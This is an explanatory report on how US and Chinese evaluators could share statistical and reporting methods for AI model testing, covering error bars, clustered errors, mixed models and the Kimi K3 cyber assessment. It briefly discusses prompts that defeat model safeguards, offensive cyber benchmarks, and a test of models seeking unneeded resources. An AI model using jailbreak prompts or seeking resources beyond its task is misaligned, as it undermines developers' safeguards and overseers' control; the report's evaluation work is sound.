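# Shared statistical and reporting methods for AI evaluation between the United States and China

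## AI evaluations and the US–China dialogue

The United States and China both test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, to find out what the models can do and whether they behave safely. In these tests, called evaluations, testers give a model a set of tasks under a fixed procedure and usually report the result as a percentage. The percentage and its stated uncertainty depend on choices such as the number of questions, the number of attempts at each, the tools available to the model, and the method for calculating uncertainty. If the two governments make these choices differently, they can test the same model and get results that are not comparable.

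Could US and Chinese evaluators agree on methods without revealing much about what their countries' models can do or what their governments worry about, and what would they gain by agreeing? The two governments have been discussing AI since May 2026, and a senior US official has named model testing as a topic, but no official exchange between them on evaluation statistics is publicly known.

### What a score measures

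Suppose testers want to know how well a model spots security flaws in computer code. They write 100 short programs, each with one planted flaw, and ask the model to name the faulty line. Each program is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. Because models pick their words partly at random, a second trial on the same item can give a different answer. The scoring rule is one point for the right line and nothing otherwise. If the model finds 80 flaws, with one trial per item, it scores 80%. If testers reuse the programs and the scoring rule on other models, they have a benchmark.

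The 80% describes those 100 programs. Usually the testers care about flawed programs of that kind in general, and a different batch of 100 might have given 77% or 84%. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates, due to chance. For a score p on n items, with one trial per item, the simple formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The reasoning is the same as for a run of coin tosses. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance (a measure of spread) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root converts the result back into the units of the score. Here, 0.8 × 0.2 is 0.16, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0016. The square root of that is 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

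The testers can use the standard error to build a confidence interval, a range around the score. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 4, or about 8 points, on either side of the score. The model's result is 80%, with an interval from 72% to 88%. The 95% describes the procedure rather than this one interval. If the testers repeated the exercise many times with new programs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

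Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so the testers would need 400 programs to reduce it to 2 points and 1,600 to reduce it to 1. The formula fails at extreme scores. If a model finds all 100 flaws, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still miss a flaw in another test.

The formula also holds only if the answers are independent. Say the testers run each of the 100 programs five times and count 400 correct answers out of 500. One team puts n = 500 into the formula and reports 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. But if the model gives the same answer to a program every time, the extra trials add no information about how it would do on other programs, and the margin should still be about 8 points. So two competent teams could start with identical answers and publish margins that differ by more than a factor of two.

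Results can differ because of elicitation as well as chance. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability the testers want to measure. A team that lets the model run the code before answering might get 90% where a team that forbids it gets 70%, and both could calculate their standard errors correctly. The teams could not reproduce each other's results unless they published their settings. A test may also lack validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is said to measure. A model's success at finding a planted flaw in a short program may be a poor predictor of whether it can break into a real network, and a larger sample would not fix that.

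### Who tests models in each country

The main civilian tester on the US side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes CAISI as having more expertise in evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones, than any other single part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntary arrangements that let CAISI test their advanced models, but CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release.

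CAISI's position has also been shaky. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June, according to press reports cited by Asia Society, administration officials told the center to pause publication of its evaluation reports while they implemented a new executive order. That order brings national security agencies into the testing of frontier models, in coordination with CAISI and with a focus on cyberattack capabilities. Separately, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

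China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The work falls to several bodies of different kinds:

- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes standards. Together with CNCERT/CC, China's cyber emergency response center, it issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Version 2.0 has a system for grading risks, and it covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
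- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has practical expertise in testing and security assessment.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory does research and evaluation. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders unveiled in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory among them. Foreign observers sometimes take it for China's version of CAISI, but the network itself does not test models. Several of its members do.

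The ministries above these technical bodies have real power. The Cyberspace Administration of China, for instance, requires developers of foundational language models to go through security assessments before it approves their services. But its authority mainly covers online content and data, and Asia Society's analysts conclude that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The institutes that could assess a dangerous capability have no authority to set national security priorities, and they do not appear to have the links to security agencies they would need to test models under classified conditions.

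The same analysts see a similar problem in Washington, where CAISI has the expertise but other agencies have the authority. They also consider CAISI an awkward diplomatic counterpart because it produces sometimes politicized assessments of Chinese companies' models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a plausible Chinese partner, has been on the US Entity List, an export blacklist, since 2025. Asia Society's analysts wrote before the first talks and expected the dialogue to push Beijing towards a smaller and more powerful group of testing institutions, so the situation may have changed since.

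The lack of authority matters more for some agreements than for others. A joint threshold for holding back a dangerous model would need officials who can enforce it, but technical institutes could, at least in principle, adopt a common way of calculating a margin of error in their own reports without enforcement. They would still need permission to talk to each other, and according to Asia Society, US officials, including those from CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

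### The official dialogue in 2026

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's analysts say this was because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it without the backing of institutions that had both technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

The current attempt began at the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol for best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the meeting, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

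The first AI talks took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations between the two countries. China's commerce ministry confirmed them on September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), from 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), named Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the leads. Neither article gives an agenda. Trade negotiators are an unusual choice for discussing model testing, and Asia Society's analysts had already pointed out that the Treasury is not traditionally a major player on AI and that Bessent's staff is small.

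Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23–25. The two sides agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their public texts differ slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level steps were important.

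Two previews of the November round give different impressions of its purpose. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), cited a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side, who said that both countries planned to take up specific problems. The article listed three possible directions: common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI discussions. The list does not include test methods, though grading risks by a common standard would eventually require a common way of measuring them.

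In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest official reference to evaluation in the sequence, but it is only a stated expectation, and the exchange could cover many things other than statistics.

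Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions evaluation or describes the meeting as a round of the AI dialogue.

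News searches in English and Chinese found no report that the November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on November 24, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have read "by November" loosely and treated the September and Shenzhen talks as enough. Either way, there is no public evidence that officials from the two countries have compared evaluation methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

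### Sorting evaluation knowledge by sensitivity

Bessent's "best practices" could mean anything from a formula in a statistics textbook to a list of prompts that get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Whether an exchange is safe depends on which of these is shared, so it helps to sort evaluation knowledge by sensitivity, meaning how much it would reveal to a rival about a country's capabilities, weaknesses or priorities.

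Statistical methods are among the least risky things to share. The standard error formula is public and very old, and a Chinese institute that learned that CAISI uses it would learn nothing about American models. Sharing a blank reporting format, which lists what a test report must state, is nearly as safe. Sharing a completed report is riskier because it contains results.

Elicitation methods are moderately sensitive. Prompts and tools that raise a model's score by 20 points would help a rival measure its own systems properly, but they might also help the rival get more work out of those systems. Scores for unreleased models are sensitive because they show how far ahead or behind a country is.

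The most sensitive materials are test questions about weapons and details of unfixed weaknesses in particular models. A good set of questions on making a pathogen more dangerous partly reveals which steps experts think are hard. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards stays useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the weakness. Similarly, the benchmark of cyber capabilities set up by the June 2026 US executive order is classified because, as Asia Society's analysts explain, published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations.

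Even in highly secret work, a method can be shared without the secret material behind it. The National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment. The agency and the company have also built classifiers, programs meant to catch nuclear-related misuse, and are sharing the methodology with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This case does not show that a method could be shared with a rival government, which is very different from sharing it with companies in the same industry.

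Statistical methods also let each country apply a common formula to its own models in its own laboratories, without handing them over. This matters because Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful safety assessment requires access to the systems under test, and Asia Society's analysts warn that Washington can easily interpret this as pressure for access to sensitive US technology.

Even the low end carries some risk. Testers decide on the smallest difference of interest, which is the smallest gap between two scores that a test should be able to detect, and choose the number of items accordingly. A government that set this difference at 1 point for biology questions and 10 points for chemistry questions would reveal something about its priorities, even if it shared no questions or scores.

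## How NIST puts an error bar on one score

In February 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-3, which gives a method for calculating the uncertainty of a benchmark score. CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory wrote it together. The document is public, so a Chinese institute could adopt the method without any agreement or contact with the US government. CAISI also opened a companion draft, NIST AI 800-2, for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft covers how to run and report benchmark tests more generally.

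*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that evaluators often report an accuracy figure without making clear what it estimates. The same percentage can estimate two different quantities, each with its own margin of error.

### Two meanings of accuracy

In the earlier example, a model found the planted flaw in 80 of 100 programs. Testers might want to know how well the model does on those 100 programs, allowing for the chance that it would answer differently next time. NIST AI 800-3 calls this benchmark accuracy. Testers might instead want to know how well the model would do on all programs of that kind, including ones nobody has written yet. NIST AI 800-3 calls this generalized accuracy.

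The best simple estimate is 80% for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the error bars differ. The programs are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so its error bar reflects only the randomness in the model's answers. The error bar for generalized accuracy also reflects the randomness in which programs were chosen.

Which accuracy to report depends on what the testers want to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner only needs to know those questions. Wang argues that most AI evaluations are different because people care about the underlying ability. This applies to a government testing for hacking skill, since real attackers will not limit themselves to the programs in a benchmark.

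Governments can still use benchmark accuracy to check each other's work. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese institute ran the same questions on the same downloadable model. The choice of questions could not explain a gap between their scores, so they would judge the gap against the error bars for benchmark accuracy. If the gap was much too large to be chance, they would know to look for a difference in prompts, tools or scoring. They might miss the problem if they used the wider error bars for generalized accuracy.

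### Where the uncertainty comes from

For any given model, each item has a success rate: the share of attempts the model would get right if it tried the item over and over. One program's flaw might be so obvious that the model always finds it, while another takes some luck and the model finds it 60% of the time. Two quantities describe the whole test:

- B, the variation between items, is the variance of these success rates across all items of that kind.
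- W, the average variation within an item, measures how much the model's answers to the same item vary. An item with success rate p contributes p(1 − p), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and largest at 50%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this split for language models, using a standard result called the law of total variance. Suppose the testers draw n items at random and run K trials on each. The model's average on one item differs from that item's true success rate by chance, and averaging over K trials cuts the variance of this error from W to W/K. The item's success rate also differs from the average for all items of its kind, with variance B. The two deviations are unrelated, so their variances add up to B + W/K. Averaging over n independent items divides the total by n:

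Variance of the estimate of generalized accuracy = B/n + W/(nK)

For benchmark accuracy, the target is the average success rate on the n items in the test. Differences between those items are part of what the testers are measuring and do not count as error, so the B term disappears:

Variance of the estimate of benchmark accuracy = W/(nK)

Suppose a test has 198 items, the size of a well-known set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and that B is 0.12 and W is 0.04. With one trial per item, the variance for generalized accuracy is (0.12 + 0.04)/198, or about 0.00081. The square root is 0.0284, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 5.6 percentage points on either side of the score. The same calculation gives the other three margins:

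| Margin of error (95%) | 1 trial per item | 10 trials per item |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | ±5.6 points | ±4.9 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |

Running ten trials per item takes ten times as much computing as running one, and it shrinks the margin for benchmark accuracy by two thirds. The margin for generalized accuracy hardly changes. Even with unlimited trials it would stay at 4.8 points, because the testers would still have only 198 questions. Collecting the same 1,980 answers from 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 1.8 points, but somebody would have to write the extra questions.

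When answers are either right or wrong, B and W always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. Here p is 80%, so they add up to 0.16. With one trial per item, the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) therefore gives a valid standard error for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it gives a margin twice as wide as necessary in this example.

As in the earlier example with 500 answers, pooling repeated trials gives the wrong margin. Here it gives 1.8 points, which is far too narrow for generalized accuracy (4.9) and too wide for benchmark accuracy (0.9). Testers can instead average the trials on each item, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. This standard error is valid for generalized accuracy and doesn't require estimating B and W separately.

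Benchmark accuracy does require an estimate of W, which takes at least two trials per item. With one trial, testers cannot tell whether a wrong answer means that the item is too hard or that the model was unlucky. Some evaluators run the whole test several times and estimate the variance from the spread of the overall scores, but Wang shows that this wastes information. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate based on the disagreement between answers to the same item.

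Repeated trials help more when W is large relative to B. In an example by Miller, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so W is twice B. Compared with a single trial, two trials cut the variance for generalized accuracy by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. In the 198-item example, W is only a third of B, so repetition can cut the variance by at most a quarter.

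Miller advises against trying to get rid of W by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. In the same example, if a temperature of zero makes the model always give its more likely answer to a true-or-false question, W falls to zero but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and averaging over repeated trials can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature also changes the model's behavior, so testers may be measuring something that users never see.

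*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a reasoning benchmark, shows both kinds of error in a real test. Scores from repeated runs of the main models had a standard deviation of 0.08 on the benchmark's scale. The standard error from having only 37 questions was 0.15. Adding the squares of the two figures and taking the square root gives a combined standard error of 0.17. An evaluator who reported only the spread between runs would have understated the uncertainty by about half.

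### Questions that come in groups

All of this assumes that testers draw the items independently, but many benchmarks have groups of related items, such as ten questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten answers carry less information than ten answers about separate passages.

Miller brought a standard solution from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. The formula adds a correction to the square of the ordinary standard error:

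SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (s − m)(t − m) over all pairs of different items in the same group

Here s and t are the scores on the two items in a pair, m is the average score on the whole test, and the sum counts each pair in both orders.

Suppose the 100 programs are 50 pairs, and the programs in each pair contain nearly the same flaw. The average score is 0.8. For each pair, the correction multiplies the two scores' differences from that average. If the model gets both programs right, the product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it gets both wrong, the product is 0.64, and if it gets one right and one wrong, it is −0.16. When the answers within pairs are unrelated, these products average zero and the standard error stays at 4 points. When the two answers always match, the products average 0.16, the correction doubles the variance, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. This is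 the same standard error that 50 independent programs would give, because the second program in each pair adds no information.

Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both standard errors for the company's models on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
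|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

On DROP, the simple formula understated the uncertainty by a factor of three. The 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H needed almost no correction, even though its questions also come in groups, so testers cannot tell from a benchmark's layout how much grouping matters.

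MGSM is the most relevant case for the United States and China. It has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and these 2,500 questions provided about as much statistical information as 700 independent ones. If the two countries built a test with every question in English and Chinese, its questions would not be independent either, so they would need to agree to treat each English-Chinese pair as a group.

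Paraphrases raise the same issue in safety testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether models turn down chances to gain resources they do not need. The test had 30 basic questions with six paraphrases each, for a total of 180 prompts. Kaplan treated the 30 questions, rather than the 180 prompts, as the independent units and resampled whole questions to calculate the uncertainty.

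### Mixed models

The formulas so far need only averages and variances. NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more elaborate approach, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. A simple version works like this:

1. Treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, with a chance p of being right.
2. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A 50% chance becomes 0 and an 80% chance becomes about 1.4. Log-odds can take any value, so adding to them never produces a chance above 100% or below zero.
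3. Write the log-odds as a sum: the ability of the model plus the easiness of the item.
4. Assume that the easiness values come from a bell curve centered on zero, and estimate the width of the curve from the data.
5. Let software find the abilities and the width that best fit all the answers.
6. To get a model's generalized accuracy, average its chance of success over the whole bell curve of items.

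The statistical model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (the abilities of the AI models) with random effects (the easiness of items, which the tester treats as draws from a larger population). Suppose an AI model's ability is 1.5. It has an 82% chance of answering an item of average easiness correctly, 92% for an item one unit easier, and 62% for an item one unit harder. The harder item lowers its chance more than the easier one raises it, so its average over many items is below 82%, and the averaging step is needed to calculate it.

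A random effect can also represent a group of related questions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a GLMM to analyze yes-or-no answers that language models gave about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) explains that item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, has much the same structure. CAISI also used odds in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It plotted capabilities, with 95% confidence intervals, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

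Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models. They used GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard, which is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which has exam-style questions in several languages. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar estimated scores but intervals of different widths. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals, repeated trials narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary, as the formulas predict. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one model is reported as better than another can depend on which accuracy is used.

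The GLMM also estimates how hard each question is. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

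A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from variation within them. This is useful for comparing two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. In "Penguins in a Table", models answer word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies" they decide whether an argument is logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both, but on the table task their results varied less when they repeated the same question and more from one question to another. Repeating each question would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which would benefit more from new questions.

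Two rival governments could share difficulty estimates for a public science test without harm, but the same estimates for a secret test on chemical weapons would show which steps current models cannot yet manage. A joint GLMM would also need both sides to pool their results on every question for every model, which the simpler formulas do not require.

### The case against mixed models

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version of a GLMM assumes that item easiness follows a bell curve, that an item's difficulty in log-odds is the same for every AI model, and that answers are independent after accounting for ability and easiness. If the Chinese-language questions in a test were easy for Chinese models and hard for American ones, a single easiness value per question would describe neither group well.

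More complex versions can relax some of these assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted GLMMs to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, with terms for models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark and for how well a model works with a particular scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and take actions. But each added term is another choice that two teams might make differently.

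Models of question difficulty may fit AI results badly. Wang cites two earlier studies in which item response theory, one such model, did not work well for language models. Wang suggests this is because a few trials cannot reliably show which questions are hard when a language model's answers to the same question vary a lot.

Two reasonable models can attribute very different shares of the variance to the same source of error if they use different scales. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzes a safety test in which AI judges classified 94% of the answers as safe. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 44% of the variance on the percentage scale, but 87% in a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which uses log-odds. The ranking of the sources of error stayed the same, but if one country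 reported 44% and the other 87%, they would seem to disagree even though they had analyzed the same data.

NIST accepts that GLMMs rely on more assumptions than the simpler methods, but says they also offer some ways to check those assumptions, and that the checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design. Its claim that GLMMs are more efficient applies only when they are "well specified", meaning that the assumptions roughly hold. NIST AI 800-3 also argues more broadly that every analysis of a benchmark relies on assumptions and that evaluators should state theirs openly.

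This is a good answer for a team with results from many models on hundreds of questions, because such a team has enough data to notice a bad fit. It is weaker for a team with one model and a short test. No check on the answers can establish that the questions represent the wider population, which the simple formula for generalized accuracy also assumes. For a first agreement between US and Chinese testers, the simple formula with clustered errors looks like the safer choice because it leaves less to argue about, although it gives wider intervals.

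### How often published scores have valid error bars

Most published benchmarks have no error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure includes every paper that used such methods, whether or not it used them correctly.

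The B/n term for generalized accuracy assumes that testers drew their items at random from a wider population, but the same review found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. In those cases, a margin of error for "all questions of this kind" is hard to interpret because nobody has defined the wider population. The review covers only conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release on their own, and it has no separate figures for government testers.

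Published error bars often understate the uncertainty about a model's general ability. Messing found that several well-known benchmarks report only the variation between repeated runs on the same items. One of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its intervals are reasonable for benchmark accuracy on those tasks, but most people read the leaderboard as a ranking of general ability. The published intervals clearly separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software used to run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. OpenAI uses a method similar to Terminal-Bench's in the reports it publishes with its models, and notes that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

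Error bars can also be too wide. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models were probably too wide on tests that give partial credit, because Meta had used the formula for right-or-wrong answers. On reading-comprehension tests they were probably too narrow, because Meta had ignored the grouping of questions.

Messing also measured error from the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge model (the AI system that grades the answers), which the formulas with B and W leave out. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the usual standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than ones that included these sources. If a published margin of 3 points were too small by that much, the correct margin would be between 5 and 7.5 points.

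More data does not solve this. In a simulation with 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals using one judge and one prompt. The target was the average over all the judges and prompts. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a single judge's opinion.

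The remedy is to average the results across several judges and prompts. On the safety test, Messing estimated that three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 3%.

If US and Chinese testers both used NIST's formulas but chose their own judge models and prompts, their margins of error would still be too small for comparing their scores. They could agree on one judge and one prompt, which would make the scores comparable, but the scores would describe only that setup. They could instead average over several judges from both countries. Messing's experiments covered only English-language tasks, so they don't provide an estimate of how much the error would grow if one team worked in Chinese.

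## How Kimi K3 was compared with US models

To answer most policy questions, governments need to know whether one model is ahead of another, and the gap between two scores has its own margin of error. When tasks are few and expensive, that margin can be wide enough to hide real differences.

British and US testers faced this problem in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and its British government counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint preliminary assessment, which they updated on August 12 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

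### The tests and the scores

The institutes used two tests of cyber ability. One, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), has 41 tasks, each based on a real, since-repaired bug in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It splits each task into 16 milestones, called flags, so that a model earns credit for partial progress. A fixed program checks the flags, which avoids the disagreement between AI judges that Messing measured.

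The other test, The Last Ones, is a single simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the highest flag | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
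| Average steps on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The decimal scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The institutes round the two Chinese models' scores in their text and show the US average only in a chart.

The institutes call K3's 32.2% a success rate but do not define the term. It cannot be the share of tasks K3 finished, because K3 finished none. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, describes the main score on its ExploitBench chart as the average share of flags a model reaches. If the institutes used the same score, K3 reached about 5 of the 16 flags on an average task and the US models reached about 12.

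The comparison shows 95% confidence intervals in charts but does not give their endpoints or explain which sources of error they cover. It does not name the US models or give the number of models in the average. For ExploitBench, it also omits the number of attempts per task, the rule for combining attempts, and the results for each task.

The rule for combining repeated runs can by itself change a score a lot. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each task and counted a flag if any of the three runs reached it. Under this rule, a model with a 50% chance of reaching a flag on each run has an 87.5% chance of getting credit for it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in their test, reached the highest flag on 18 of the 41 tasks. On those 18 tasks, it succeeded in a median of two runs out of three, so averaging over single runs would give it a score of between 9 and 15 tasks.

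The comparison also depends on which US models are chosen. In May, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, five of them American, and none reached the highest flag under the main setup. K3's zero out of 41 would have tied it with all five on that measure. The institutes compared K3 with "the most cyber-capable" US models, so the 44-point gap measures how far K3 is behind the strongest US models.

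### The error of a difference

Take two models that attempt the 100 programs from the earlier example. Model A finds 80 of the flaws and model B finds 70. By the simple formula, their standard errors are 4.0 and 4.6 points. The standard error of the 10-point gap is:

SE(diff) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. It is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly from item to item, and 0 if model A's score on an item doesn't help predict model B's.

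The first two terms are added because an error in either score is also an error in the gap. The last term removes the error that the two scores share. If the batch happens to contain a lot of hard programs, both scores drop and the gap barely changes.

If the models attempted two separate batches, r would be zero. The standard error of the gap would be √(16 + 21), or 6.1 points, and the 95% margin would be 11.9 points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. If they attempted the same batch and r was 0.5, the standard error would fall to 4.3 points and the margin to 8.5, so the gap would be statistically significant. The models' separate intervals, 72% to 88% and 61% to 79%, overlap in both cases, so a reader who checked only for overlap would miss the significant difference in the second.

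Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra questions, and advises testers to publish the correlation along with the scores. Readers can then calculate the error of the gap without seeing either model's results on individual questions, which would suit two governments willing to share only totals. They would lose the benefit if each tested its own models on its own secret questions.

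### How many tasks a comparison needs

Testers can calculate the number of items they need before they start. Let d be the smallest difference between models A and B that they want to detect, and let v be the variance across items of model A's score minus model B's. The average difference over n independent items has a standard error of √(v/n).

By the usual standard, testers call a gap real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true gap is d. The observed gap will vary around d, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For the test to detect the gap 80% of the time, d must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff:

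d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(v/n)

Solving for n gives the sample-size rule:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

The 80% is the power of the test. For right-or-wrong items with one trial each, v is close to the share of items on which the two models get different results, so v = 0.2 means their results differ on about one item in five. With that value, a 3-point gap needs about 1,740 items and a 10-point gap needs about 157. Anyone who knows n and v can calculate d, so publishing a sample size can disclose d.

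ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so if v is 0.2, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. It would miss a true gap of 10 points about 70% of the time.

Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, using v = 1/9. That value is an arithmetic error, because the example's inputs (two variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5) give v = 1/12 and about 730 questions. Miller's advice that new tests should have around 1,000 questions is still reasonable for gaps of that size.

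Repeating each question reduces only the part of v that comes from variation between answers to the same question. Using the corrected figure, a 198-question test could detect a gap of about 13 points with one trial per question and 7 points with ten, if answers vary as much as in another of Miller's examples.

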